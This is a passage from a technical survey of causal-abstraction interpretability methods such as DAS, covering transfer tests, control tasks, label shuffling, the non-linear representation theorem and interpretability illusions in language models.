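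They then rebuilt the subspaces 99 times after shuffling the labels "confident" and "doubtful". At rank two, all 99 rebuilt subspaces did at least as well as the real one, and at rank four, 66 did. This is probably because each patch still copies from a real prompt of the opposite version, so any subspace that covers much of the variation between prompts will carry much of the difference between the two versions, whatever labels were used to build it. The test on new subjects ruled out dependence on the original 36, but it could not show whether the effect was specific to the real labels.

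### From paintings to beliefs

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* tests whether a subspace transfers between constructions. A typical prompt describes a cup that is blue in reality but green in a painting, and ends with "Consider the cup." Other prompts replace the painting with somebody's belief, a past state or a hypothetical situation. The hypothesis is that the model keeps both colours and selects one using a "space index" that works the same way for every construction. The study trains DAS subspaces at the final mention of the cup, with the colour from the alternative situation as the desired output.

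The results within one construction depend on the rank. In Qwen2.5-3B, on held-out prompts, they were as follows.

| Intervention | Share of outputs changed to the painting's colour |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.583 |
| Difference of means | 0.583 |
| DAS, rank 1 | 0.883 |
| DAS, rank 2 | 0.967 |
| DAS, rank 4, 8 or 16 | 1.000 |

The random direction's score is the baseline, and it is high because patching along almost any direction transfers some information about the painting's colour. At rank one, DAS scores 0.30 higher. The table comes from a single run. Over three random seeds, the rank-one score averaged 0.96 and ranged from 0.88 to 1.00, so the apparent gain from rank one to rank two may just be variation between seeds.

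For transfer between constructions, the paper uses an index that takes both a floor and a ceiling into account:

transfer index = (cross-type rate − floor) / (within-type rate − floor).

The cross-type rate is the share of outputs that change as intended when a subspace trained on one construction is used on another. The within-type rate is the same share on the training construction, and the floor is the rate for a random subspace of the same rank. An index of 0 means the trained subspace transfers no better than a random one, and 1 means it works as well on the new construction as on the training one. Before running the test, the researchers decided that an index of at least 0.7 would count as evidence for a single mechanism.

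At rank eight, random subspaces changed 0.28 to 0.38 of the outputs. For Qwen, the cross-type rates lay between 0.81 and 0.85. Taking 0.83 as the rate and 0.37 as the floor gives

(0.83 − 0.37) / (1.00 − 0.37) = 0.46 / 0.63 = 0.73,

which is the value that the paper reports. The within-type rate was 1.00 for all three models in the table.

| Model | Average transfer index | Lowest of three seeds | Highest of three seeds | Cross-type rate |
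|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.79 to 0.84 |

All three averages pass the bar, but the lowest seeds for Qwen and Falcon3 do not. The result also depends on the floor. The floor of 0.583 from the rank-one experiment would be wrong here because it belongs to a different measurement, but using it would give an index of only 0.59 for a cross-type rate of 0.83. Fixing the bar in advance gives less protection if researchers can choose the floor afterwards.

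A subspace trained on one painting sentence also worked on 98% to 100% of prompts with the paraphrases "shows", "depicts" and "according to", which is good evidence that it does not rely on the template. A subspace trained on past states also changed the output for future states, a construction not in the original set, at rates of 0.81 to 0.90, compared with a floor of about 0.3.

However, every construction uses the same four colours, so a subspace that simply carried a colour word from source to base would also transfer. The paper tests for this by using a painting prompt as the source, with a different colour from the one in the base's painting. A subspace that carried the colour would produce the source's colour, while one that selected the painting over reality would produce the colour of the base's painting. In three sizes of Qwen, the output changed to the colour of the base's painting,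 and the source's colour appeared at a rate of at most 0.13. Carrying a colour word is therefore an unlikely explanation for the painting subspaces, and this test is stronger evidence on that point than the transfer index.

### New answers and new labels

To test transfer to new answers, Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on questions with uppercase labels, froze the subspaces, and then relabelled the options in the source and the base separately. The subspaces behaved alike whether they came from Muratore and Mathis's own method, a variant of it that used only the network's top answer as its target, or DAS.

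With lowercase labels in both prompts, the patched model gave the label at the source's position every time. With digits in the source and the original letters in the base, it did so on 92% to 96% of pairs. With digits in the base, it did so on only 45% to 49%, even though the unpatched model correctly answers 95% of the questions with digit labels. Without any patch, the model gives the label at the source's position on about 32% of pairs, because the correct position is the same in both prompts in a third of the test.

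Changing the labels in one prompt at a time helps to locate the failure. Digit sources worked, so the subspace must be able to pick up the position from a prompt with digits. The failure arises in the base run, where the later layers apparently also use something outside the subspace to choose a digit. Muratore and Mathis conclude that digit prompts do not rely on the subspace alone. If they had only changed the labels in both prompts at once, they could not have told whether the failure came from the source or the base run.

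The same experiments provide direct evidence against the patch copying the source's answer. In 44 test pairs with the original letters, the source's label differed from the label at the source's position in the base. The patched network gave the label at that position in 67% to 77% of these pairs and the source's own label in 5% to 9%. An answer–foil push is unlikely to produce this pattern, because the correct token depends on how each base prompt arranges its labels.

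The mental-spaces study includes a harder test where the new answer follows from the old one. The prompt adds a rule that blue and green items go to Anna and red and brown items go to Ben. Qwen applies the rule without error. A subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time but never changed the person. A second subspace, trained to change the person, did so every time and also changed the reported colour in 32% of cases.

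If the first subspace had set a colour variable that the rest of the computation uses, the person should have changed too. The paper concludes that the model uses different subspaces to report a colour and to reason with it. The same failure would occur if the first subspace only influenced which colour word the model was about to print. In Falcon3, the corresponding subspace changed the person in 49% of cases, so the separation is less clear. Pythia cannot apply the rule in the first place, so the paper rightly treats its result as uninterpretable.

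A change of format can block transfer even if the operation stays the same. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) transfers internal states between prompts that teach a task through examples. Transfer was 0% between a task that gives a word's length as "5" and one that gives it as "five", but 90% between tasks whose output formats had a similar structure. The paper takes this as evidence that the network stores a template for the output more than the abstract identity of the task. If that is right, including a variable for "the task" in the causal model would be a mistake that no choice of subspace could fix.

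### From colours to materials, and from text to images

Shih and colleagues tested their directions on a second task, in which the false claim is about what an object is made of. None of the twelve possible materials is also an answer in the colour task. They compared directions from the evaluated task with directions from the other task, and took the copied values from the evaluated task in both cases so only the directions differed.

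They measured the effect by gap closure. The natural gap is the difference between how often the model follows a confident claim and how often it follows a doubtful one. They swapped the coordinates in both directions, added the two effects and divided the sum by the natural gap, so the score would be 2 if each swap closed the whole gap.

| Evaluated task | Directions from the same task | Directions from the other task | Difference (95% interval) |
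|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.736 | 0.214 | 0.522 (0.389–0.667) |
| Materials | 0.574 | 0.085 | 0.489 (0.364–0.604) |

The colour test reuses the 36 subjects from which the colour directions came, which may favour those directions. The material test uses 84 new objects and gives nearly the same difference, so this overlap is unlikely to be the main explanation. Because the 400 colour test pairs concern only 36 subjects, the bootstrap for the colour interval resamples whole subjects, each with all its pairs.

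These directions are differences of means and were not trained on answers, so they cannot have the memorisation artefact suspected in DAS. They still lost between 70% and 85% of their effect on the other task. Poor transfer alone therefore cannot show that a DAS subspace depends on memorisation.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, made a similar comparison with DAS. They gave Gemma4-12B-it additions and subtractions, as text or as an image of the same expression, and trained a 22-dimensional subspace for each of the four combinations of operation and modality. Their recovery score has the same form as the transfer index, with a random subspace as the floor and the subspace trained on the new condition as the ceiling. The old subspace recovered 77% of the effect on average when only the operation changed, and 53% when only the modality changed.

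### What a shared output can explain

All four conditions in the number study end in the same ten digits, so a subspace that pushed the output towards particular digits would transfer to some degree even if the network had no common representation of number. To test for this, Juan and colleagues identified the nine dimensions that separate the ten digits in the output layer and removed them from the trained subspaces. Accuracy on complete answers fell from 0.70–0.87 to below 0.01. Removing nine random dimensions left accuracies of 0.34 to 0.79.

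Almost all of the effect on the next digit therefore passes through directions that the output layer reads immediately, so successful transfer at this late site cannot show that the network uses a shared number variable. This does not make the subspaces artefacts, because a network that has calculated a sum must at some point represent the digit it is about to print.

The remaining 13 dimensions provide better evidence. The output layer cannot read them directly, and patching them alone produced the complete intended answer in only 3% to 6% of cases. Juan and colleagues then took pairs of numbers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and combined the nine output-related dimensions from one number with the other 13 from its partner. The model wrote the shared first digit as before, and in 78% of cases its preferred second digit was the partner's. A push towards the next token would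 not have this delayed effect. These dimensions apparently hold information about the whole number that the model uses in later steps.

Tests on other tasks should change the possible outputs along with the task, as Shih and colleagues did with colours and materials. If both tasks share their answers, as in the mental-spaces study, researchers also need a control in which copying the answer and setting the variable lead to different outputs. Testing on new pairs alone is not enough, since Tanyel and Ayvaz found that trained directions still have a larger effect than whole-state patching on held-out pairs.

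### What a failed transfer can mean

A subspace may fail to transfer for reasons other than memorisation. The network may be unable to do the new task, as with Pythia and the sorting rule. It may use a different mechanism for the new task, in which case the subspace could still be a correct finding about the first one. Patching at the chosen site may also be too weak to change anything, whichever subspace is used.

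Shih and colleagues ran into this last difficulty with facts about countries and US states. The direction from one set separated confident from doubtful prompts in the other almost perfectly, yet the largest effect of swapping along it was 0.038. They patched only one layer at a time here, whereas the colour and material tests patched eight layers in the same run. They note that single-layer swaps had a smaller effect on colours too, and leave open whether patching several layers in the same run would work for states and countries. A useful check is to train a subspace on the new task at the same site, because if that subspace also fails, the failure of the transferred one is uninformative.

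The network may also hold the same information in different coordinates. Juan and colleagues found that what looked like two mechanisms largely shared one geometry, in different orientations. They fitted a rotation and a single scale factor to turn changes in one subspace into changes in another. Across modalities, this raised recovery from 53% to 91% on expressions left out of the fit. The rotation alone gave 72%, the scale factor alone gave less than 1%, and random rotations failed.

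Shih and colleagues got a similar result with single directions. Colour directions barely worked on materials, but writing values from colour prompts along the material directions closed 0.684 of the gap. A control that broke the link between the values and the claims' authority closed 0.077. They suggest that poor transfer may come from differences in prompts, geometry or scale, and that it does not rule out a shared nonlinear representation.

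Neither result shows that the original subspace controls the variable across tasks. Both procedures write into a subspace or direction found on the new task, so they test whether the two tasks organise their information alike. Two subspaces might also match after a rotation because each pushes towards the same digits. To check for this, Juan and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 13 dimensions outside the digit output. On numbers not used in the fit, the fitted maps identified the correct number among 20 candidates in 75.5% of cases, compared with 38.3% for random subspaces outside the digit output and 5% by chance.

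### Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can also test a localised variable by using it to predict something other than the effect of a patch. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, use DAS subspaces to predict whether a model's answer to an unfamiliar prompt is correct. One of their tasks is the price question that Wu and colleagues gave Alpaca, with changes such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign.

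Their best method copies the localised variable from a run on the unfamiliar prompt into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. It then measures how much probability the patched runs give to the model's original answer to the unfamiliar prompt. They treat a high probability as a sign that the model is still using the mechanism found on familiar data, and therefore that its original answer is right.

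Huang and colleagues scored the predictions by AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. The method improved average AUC-ROC across five tasks by 13.84% over earlier methods, including the model's confidence in its own output. On familiar data, the methods based on causal variables were only about as good as confidence or slightly better.

A pair lookup should not help with such predictions, because it contains no information about unfamiliar prompts. An answer–foil push could help a little, because it may copy how strongly the model favours a token. But a subspace that copied only this preference should not do better than the model's confidence, which measures the preference directly. The advantage on unfamiliar data is therefore evidence that the subspaces hold something beyond a lookup or a token preference, though this may not be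 the variable named in the causal model.

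## Controls in which there is no mechanism to find

Tests on new data can show that a subspace fails, but they don't measure how high a method could score when the network has no mechanism to find. Researchers measure this by running the same training in cases where they know there is no mechanism, so any score comes from the method itself.

Researchers can remove the mechanism by giving the network random weights, or by keeping the trained network and setting arbitrary target outputs unrelated to the input. Arbitrary targets are usually the closer comparison, because the subspace still acts through the same trained layers as in the real experiment. In a random network, the layers above the intervention site are also random and may respond quite differently to a change in the state.

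A high control score shows how well training can do when there is no mechanism to find. It doesn't prove that the score on the real task is an artefact, because on that task the same training may have found and used a mechanism.

### Control tasks for probes

The idea comes from work on probes. A probe that labels words by part of speech may be accurate because the network's states encode parts of speech, or because the probe has memorised which words are nouns, verbs and so on. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Author", for example, might always get label 7. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the label of each word. Memorisation also works on new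 sentences if the words are familiar.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels, its selectivity would be only 2 points, and we could infer little about the network from the 97%.

A control for DAS has to test more than a control for a probe does. A probe produces its label directly, but a subspace intervention must change the state so that the network's remaining layers produce the arbitrary output. A high control score therefore depends on those layers as well as on the number of parameters in the subspace.

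### A random network and irrelevant words

Wu and colleagues ran an early version of this control in their study of Alpaca. They gave LLaMA-7B, which has Alpaca's architecture, random weights and trained Boundless DAS on its first layer for the same price task. The network solved close to 0% of the task, but the alignments found at different tokens had an IIA between 0% and 69%.

The best alignment's 69% is only 3 points above the 66% that a dummy model would score by always giving the more frequent of "yes" and "no". In the alignments near that level, the subspace had shifted probability towards "yes" or "no" but did not distinguish between them. This is still a considerable change to a network that had almost never produced the right word. The subspace that shifted probability to "dog" and "give", two words with no connection to prices, came from the same network.

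The same study tested whether the alignments survive changes to the prompt. In Alpaca, an alignment trained on the interval from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars had a maximum IIA of 0.94, and it reached 0.95 on the interval from 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. The maximum was 0.83 when 20 irrelevant passages preceded the instruction, and also when the answers changed to "True" and "False". In the random network, IIA fell to 0 on all these checks.

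It also fell to 0% when Wu and colleagues moved the subspace to a second random network with a different seed. This result is weaker evidence of an artefact because two separately trained networks would probably represent the same variable in different coordinates, so a genuine subspace might also fail this check.

Random rotations gave an IIA of about 0.50 for the boundary models, which shows that the choice of subspace matters. But they involve no training, so they cannot measure how far training can overfit. Wu and colleagues also trained on the token just before the first digit of the price. Alpaca processes tokens from left to right, so its state there cannot contain the result of comparing the price with a bound. If base and source have the same instruction, their states at that token are identical and interchanging them has no effect. If the instructions differ, the states differ too,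 and a learned subspace could use that difference even though it contains no information about the price.

Wu and colleagues thought that the structure in the random network had arisen by chance and that very large models might be more prone to this.

### "Dog" and "give" in CausalGym

In 2024, Arora and colleagues turned the irrelevant words into a systematic control. For each of CausalGym's 29 tasks, they replaced the two possible answers with "dog" and "give". In a pronoun task, for instance, "dog" replaced "he" and "give" replaced "she". They then trained and tested the interventions as before, on nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each intervention changed a single direction.

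The table gives their averages over all tasks for Pythia-1b. The overall effect is an average log odds ratio.

| Method | Overall effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference of means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Principal component analysis | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS has almost three times the probe's effect but is less selective. The difference in selectivity depends on model size. DAS was more selective in the three smallest models, by 0.46 at 14 million parameters and by 0.01 at 70 million. It was less selective in the other six, and at 6.9 billion parameters it scored 2.48 against the probe's 3.79. Arora and colleagues concluded that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training. A 2026 re-analysis of CausalGym compares the effects with whole-state patching instead.

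They also applied DAS to checkpoints of Pythia-1b from different stages of training, on two grammatical tasks. DAS found an effect at every stage, even before the model had learned anything. In the trained model, however, DAS and the probe largely agreed on which words mattered most at each layer. For example, in the choice between "any" and "some", information about negation passed from the word "that" to the auxiliary verb and then to the main verb. Comparing sites may therefore be informative even if DAS inflates the size of the effect at all of them.

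### Why subtraction does not give the control score

Subtracting the selectivity from the overall effect (10.74 − 3.34 = 7.40) does not give the DAS score on the control task, because Arora and colleagues calculate the two measures differently. For the overall effect, they take the region of the sentence with the largest effect at each layer, then average over layers. For selectivity, they subtract the control effect from the real effect at each site before taking the largest value at each layer. The two maxima can therefore fall on different regions.

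Suppose one layer has these made-up effects:

| Region | Real task | Control task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Last word before the verb | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The overall effect of 10 comes from the subject, and the selectivity of 5 comes from the last word. Subtracting the selectivity from the overall effect gives 5, but the largest control effect is 8.

The published numbers give a lower bound on the control effect. Let R be the largest real effect at a layer, C the largest control effect and S the largest difference between the real and control effects in the same region. In the region where the real effect is R, the control effect is at most C, so the difference is at least R − C. Therefore S ≥ R − C, which gives C ≥ R − S. Averaging over layers and tasks preserves this inequality. If we summarise the control task in the same way as the real one, the DAS control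 score for Pythia-1b is at least 7.40. A score of 7.40 corresponds to multiplying the odds between two irrelevant words by about 1,600.

| Model | DAS effect R | DAS selectivity S | Lowest possible control score R − S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14m | 3.94 | 1.84 | 2.10 |
| Pythia-70m | 7.60 | 2.87 | 4.73 |
| Pythia-410m | 10.24 | 3.96 | 6.28 |
| Pythia-1b | 10.74 | 3.34 | 7.40 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 9.95 | 2.48 | 7.47 |

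The bound is 53% of the real effect in the smallest model and 75% in the largest, which is consistent with the suspicion that DAS can memorise more in larger models.

For the probe, R − S = 3.66 − 4.24 = −0.58. A similar argument shows that the probe's average control effect is −0.58 or lower at the regions that determine its selectivity. On average, patching along the probe direction there moved the output towards the wrong one of the two irrelevant words, and subtracting this negative effect raised the probe's selectivity. Without that increase, its selectivity would be at most 3.66, which is still above the 3.34 of DAS but by a smaller margin.

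This happens because DAS and the probe use the labels differently. DAS trains a new direction for "dog" and "give". The probe is trained only on states and classes, and the classes are the same in both tasks, so its direction should stay the same. The effect of that direction on "dog" and "give" is incidental and can have either sign, so choosing the region with the largest difference favours regions where the effect happens to be negative. Selectivity therefore measures how well DAS can fit new outputs, but for the probe it measures only a side effect of a fixed direction.

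### What the control keeps

CausalGym's control uses arbitrary answer words, such as "dog" and "give", but still matches every singular subject with one word and every plural subject with the other. An answer–foil push between the two words can therefore succeed on new pairs as well as on the training pairs.

The control replaces w, the gradient of the log odds, in the approximation (w·d)(d·Δ), but leaves Δ, the difference between the source and base states, unchanged, so DAS can detect the subject's number as well as before. The result shows that DAS can redirect the output to arbitrary tokens and that the effect carries over to held-out pairs. It provides no evidence that DAS memorises individual pairs.

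Replacing "is" and "are" with "dog" and "give" can also affect the score for a reason unrelated to the method. "Is" and "are" occur in similar contexts, so the output layer may represent them by similar vectors, while the vectors for "dog" and "give" are probably further apart. The same change in the state could then shift the log odds of "dog" over "give" by more than those of "is" over "are". A control with two unrelated words may therefore exaggerate how easily DAS redirects the output between two related ones. Using several arbitrary word pairs would show how much this matters.

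Arora and colleagues explain that they could not copy Hewitt and Liang's control exactly because the label in CausalGym already depends on the type of the input word. A plural noun takes a plural verb, so a control that kept the classes could not also give each noun its own random label.

### Shuffling the labels pair by pair

The control must break up the classes to measure memorisation of single pairs. Here is one way to do this with CausalGym's sentences.

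1. For each pair of sentences, toss a coin. For "author/authors near the senators", a plural source might call for "dog", while for "minister/ministers near the pilot" it calls for "give".
2. Keep the assignment consistent when base and source change places. If the plural source calls for "dog", the singular source in the same pair calls for "give".
3. Train DAS at the same site, with the same rank and number of steps as on the real task.
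4. Measure the effect on the training pairs, since a lookup should have no systematic effect on new ones.
5. Repeat the procedure with new coin tosses, to see how much the score varies from one assignment to another.

The subject's number now doesn't help predict the word, and neither does any other feature that all the plural subjects share, because the correct word for a plural source is "dog" about as often as "give". Any score clearly above zero must come from differences between the pairs.

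The capacity estimate for lookups, 1/(2√n), is 0.035 for the 200 distinct pairs in CausalGym's training data, compared with 0.5 for a shared push. By this estimate, DAS should score about fourteen times lower than with intact classes. It could still get the sign right for every pair, so IIA might look better than the log odds ratio. The actual score could be higher or lower than this estimate, because in a real network many differences overlap and the response is not linear.

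Tossing one coin per noun instead of one per pair would be closer to Hewitt and Liang's design. "Author/authors" would then have the same assignment in every sentence, and a subspace that had memorised that assignment would also succeed on new sentences with that noun. The table compares the three versions.

| How the control assigns words | What DAS can exploit | Expected result on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
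| By class, as in CausalGym | Any feature that separates the classes | Works |
| By noun | The identity of each noun | Works for training nouns only |
| By pair | Details of each pair | No systematic effect |

Shih and colleagues applied a similar principle when they shuffled the labels "confident" and "doubtful" 99 times. But they computed their directions from average states rather than training them on the network's outputs, so their shuffles did not measure how much such training can memorise.

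### A theorem about unrestricted maps

These controls concern linear subspaces, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require an alignment map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function at each layer, then any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. Their result covers interchange interventions, including nested ones in which the copied state comes from a run that was itself patched. For Alpaca, it would mean that a suitable map exists for each of the four causal models of the price task, including the two that linear maps failed to fit.

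The theorem rests on five assumptions.

| Assumption | Meaning | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on | Inputs made of arbitrary real numbers. Text and digital images satisfy it |
| No lost information | Different inputs lead to different states at every layer | Layers that discard or merge information |
| Reachable outputs | At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it | Output layers that can never rank certain tokens first |
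| Enough room | The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable a coordinate in the right order, with one to spare in each layer | Very small networks |
| Correct network | The network solves the task | Untrained networks |

Sutter and colleagues regard these assumptions as reasonable for language models. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely loses no information about its input, ignoring rounding error.

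The proof constructs a map that works as a lookup table. In a layer that should hold one variable, only countably many states can occur, but there are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give each state new coordinates, each of which identifies the state on its own. For example, the map might send the state for "The author near the senators" to (0.1, 0.2) and the state for "The authors near the senators" to (0.3, 0.4). Either number is enough to tell which sentence the network has read, and therefore what value the variable should have.

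Copying the first coordinate from the plural sentence into the singular one gives (0.3, 0.2), which no sentence produces. The map must still turn this vector back into a network state, but nothing so far determines which one, so we can choose any unused state from which the remaining layers produce "are". At least one state produces "are" because every output is reachable. Small changes to that state do not alter the output, so uncountably many states do so, which leaves enough unused ones to keep the map invertible.

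With 100 sentences there are 9,900 mixed vectors of this kind, and the construction picks a suitable state for each one separately. The full proof repeats this step layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to preserve the values of earlier variables. The map therefore contains all the desired answers, which Sutter and colleagues themselves call a form of extreme overfitting.

A linear map cannot set the patched state separately for each mixture of base and source, because once training has fixed P, the same formula gives the patched state for every pair.

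### A map that does the computing

An unrestricted map can also succeed without a lookup table, by carrying out part of the algorithm itself. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example, a circuit for the hierarchical equality task with two internal values, L and A. L is 1 if the left pair is equal, and A is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four objects. The output copies A, so L has no effect.

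The usual causal model for this task compares L with R, which is 1 if the right pair is equal. The circuit never computes R as a separate value, but a reversible map can calculate it by turning (L, A) into (L, R), where R is 1 if L and A are the same and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the base has an unequal left pair and an equal right pair, so L = 0, A = 0 and R = 1. Copying "the left pair is equal" from a source should change the answer to 1. If we set L to 1 directly in the circuit, the output stays at 0. If we apply the map first, (0, 0) becomes (0, 1). Setting the first value to 1 then gives (1, 1), and undoing the map gives L = 1 and A = 1. The output is now 1, as the causal model predicts, but it changed because the map computed a new answer and wrote it into A.

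No linear interchange can change A in the way the causal model requires. Suppose the base is (L, A) = (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0) in one case, and the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1) in another. The source minus the base is (1, 0) in both cases, so a linear interchange makes the same edit in each. But the causal model requires A to rise in one case and fall in the other.

Geiger and colleagues use the example to ask whether we would want to say that such a circuit implements the algorithm. The map's rule is correct for every input, including inputs nobody used to find it, so memorisation is not the problem here.

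### Reversible networks as alignment maps

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but gradient descent might not find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it does by repeating DAS with reversible networks as alignment maps. Each layer of a reversible network splits the state into two parts and adds to each part a learned function of the other. Subtracting the same functions in the opposite order recovers the original state exactly. Adding layers or hidden units makes the map more complex.

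The first experiments used hierarchical equality and a small network with 16 units per hidden layer. With a linear map, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS study. With a ten-layer reversible map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the earlier conclusion about where the network holds the two relations depends on the choice of map. For the rival causal model that stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% even with the reversible map. Further experiments suggested that the network's states contained this identity and that the map was too small to use it.

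The most complex map reached an IIA above 80% on an untrained version of the network in the best of five runs. The scores of simpler maps rose as the network was trained.

They then turned to indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the correct continuation is "Juana". The causal model has one binary variable for whether the two names repeat in the same order (ABAB) or in reverse (ABBA). Changing this variable should change the answer to the other name.

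The Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million did not. With random weights, models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100%. After training, the two smallest scored lower. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the states of these small models bunch together in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

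They followed Pythia-410m through its training, during which it began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | Interchange intervention accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Reversible, 8 layers | Almost perfect throughout, even with random weights |
| Reversible, 4 layers | Similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training proceeds |
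| Linear | Follows the model's own accuracy and is almost perfect only at the end |

A perfect fit therefore requires a less complex map as the network learns. We would expect this if training gradually builds the variable into the network, leaving less for the map to do. We can learn something about whether Pythia-410m can do the task from a perfect score with a one-layer map, but not from a perfect score with an eight-layer map.

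### Does the map have to generalise?

These scores come from held-out test data, so the maps had not simply memorised pairs, but the same names could appear in the training and test sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, the map failed to generalise and test IIA was low. They conclude that generalisation should be crucial to causal abstraction analysis because it distinguishes understanding the network from memorising training patterns.

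For the names, this requirement rejects maps that would pass a test on new sentences with familiar names. This is consistent with the Alpaca study, in which the alignment for the random network failed when the prompts changed.

The equality task shows why generalisation may not be enough to establish that a map has found a mechanism. The task's objects are random vectors, so memorising the training objects should help little in the test, yet the map still exceeded 80% on an untrained network. The map probably learned to compare objects. An untrained network can preserve its input almost intact, and a sufficiently complex map can then recover the objects, compute whether a pair is equal, and produce a state that leads to the right output. Like the map for the idle value L in the circuit, it would generalise because it had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues note that their maps generalised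 to unseen data in several experiments, and they leave open what makes this possible.

Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that questions about implementation are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. Huang and colleagues, for example, used localised variables to predict a network's errors on unfamiliar prompts. A map that solves the task by itself should predict such errors poorly, because it need not fail where the network fails. Huang and colleagues used linear subspaces, so this would have to be tested with nonlinear maps.

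### Restricting the map to linear ones

The simplest reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues build this kind of restriction into their definition, in which a network implements an algorithm relative to a suitable class of translations, such as the linear functions. On this view, the theorem shows that the class of all invertible functions is too large, and is not evidence against causal abstraction in general.

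They give two reasons to take linear maps seriously. First, research on arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax has had considerable success with linear directions. Second, neuroscientists often assume that if a linear function can extract information from a group of neurons, later parts of the brain can easily use it too. This argument is somewhat plausible for artificial networks, because each layer also begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs.

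The same paper describes evidence against a general rule. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols use onion representations, in which the direction of a vector gives the symbol and its size gives the position in the sequence. A linear map cannot separate the two. In pretrained large language models, however, the paper reports no known causal variable with a nonlinear representation as of 2025. It also reports disagreement in neuroscience, where some researchers consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others consider them too restrictive.

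Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis for Pythia-410m because the linear map's score followed the model's accuracy, but they say they cannot formally justify this intuition. The linear map also sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, which suggests that it may have learned part of the task.

Restricting the maps to be linear rules out the lookup table in the proof, but CausalGym's interventions were linear and one-dimensional, and they still strongly shifted the output between "dog" and "give". The difference from the result on indirect object identification may come partly from the layers above the site, which are trained in CausalGym's control and random in the untrained Pythia models. The scores also differ, and CausalGym's log odds ratio can be large even if neither word becomes the most likely output. A linear map that fails on a random network has therefore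 passed that control, but it could still fail CausalGym's.

### Limiting complexity

Researchers could allow nonlinear maps but penalise their complexity. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same debate about probes. Proposals included subtracting a control score, as Hewitt and Liang did, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring how many bits it takes to describe the labels with the help of the probe. Sutter and colleagues judge that none of these settled the debate for probes, and that there is no principled way to balance accuracy and complexity for alignment maps either.

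Complexity is hard to measure, and the number of parameters is a poor guide. A k-dimensional linear subspace of a D-dimensional state has k(D − k) free parameters, so one that covers half of a 1,024-dimensional state has 262,144. For the same state, a reversible layer made from two small networks with 64 hidden units each has about half as many parameters, roughly 131,000, but it can represent nonlinear functions that no linear subspace can. Depth isn't a reliable measure either, because one wide layer can be more powerful than several narrow ones.

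Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by training exactly the same kind of map on the trained network and on a copy with random weights. They then don't need to put a number on the map's complexity. They can find the simplest map that fits the trained network and check whether it also fits the random one. In Pythia-410m, a one-layer reversible map would show a difference between the two networks, while an eight-layer map would not. The comparison still doesn't establish how large the difference should be, and it also has the weakness that random upper layers may be harder to control than trained ones.

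Complexity matters for the algorithm as well as for the map. Suppose a network follows the equality algorithm except for a mistake on one pair of inputs. A second algorithm that includes the mistake would fit the network perfectly, so choosing by IIA alone would always favour it. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm might still be the better explanation, partly because simple algorithms may be more useful for prediction. With the simpler algorithm, we can also say that the network misrepresents the pair as equal, whereas under the second algorithm, the mistake counts as correct behaviour.

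*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation and calls for further theory to complement it. One reason is that, under the exact definition, an abstraction either holds or does not, which makes partial explanations hard to assess. Most published DAS results are partial explanations. A control score provides a baseline for the particular network, site and kind of map, but there is no general rule yet for how far above that baseline a result must be.

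## Effects that run through pathways the network does not normally use

Control tasks measure what training can achieve when there is no mechanism to find, but they don't show how a direction produces its effect on the real task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a direction can succeed on new names and sentences through a pathway that carries no signal when the network runs without intervention. They call this an interpretability illusion.

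The misleading direction is the sum of two others. The first is a causally disconnected direction, along which the state changes with the input but the change does not affect later layers. The second is a dormant direction, like the third coordinate in the earlier four-dimensional example. Patching along either alone has no effect. Patching along their sum moves the state along both, by an amount that depends on how far the base and source differ along the disconnected direction.

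### A network with three hidden units

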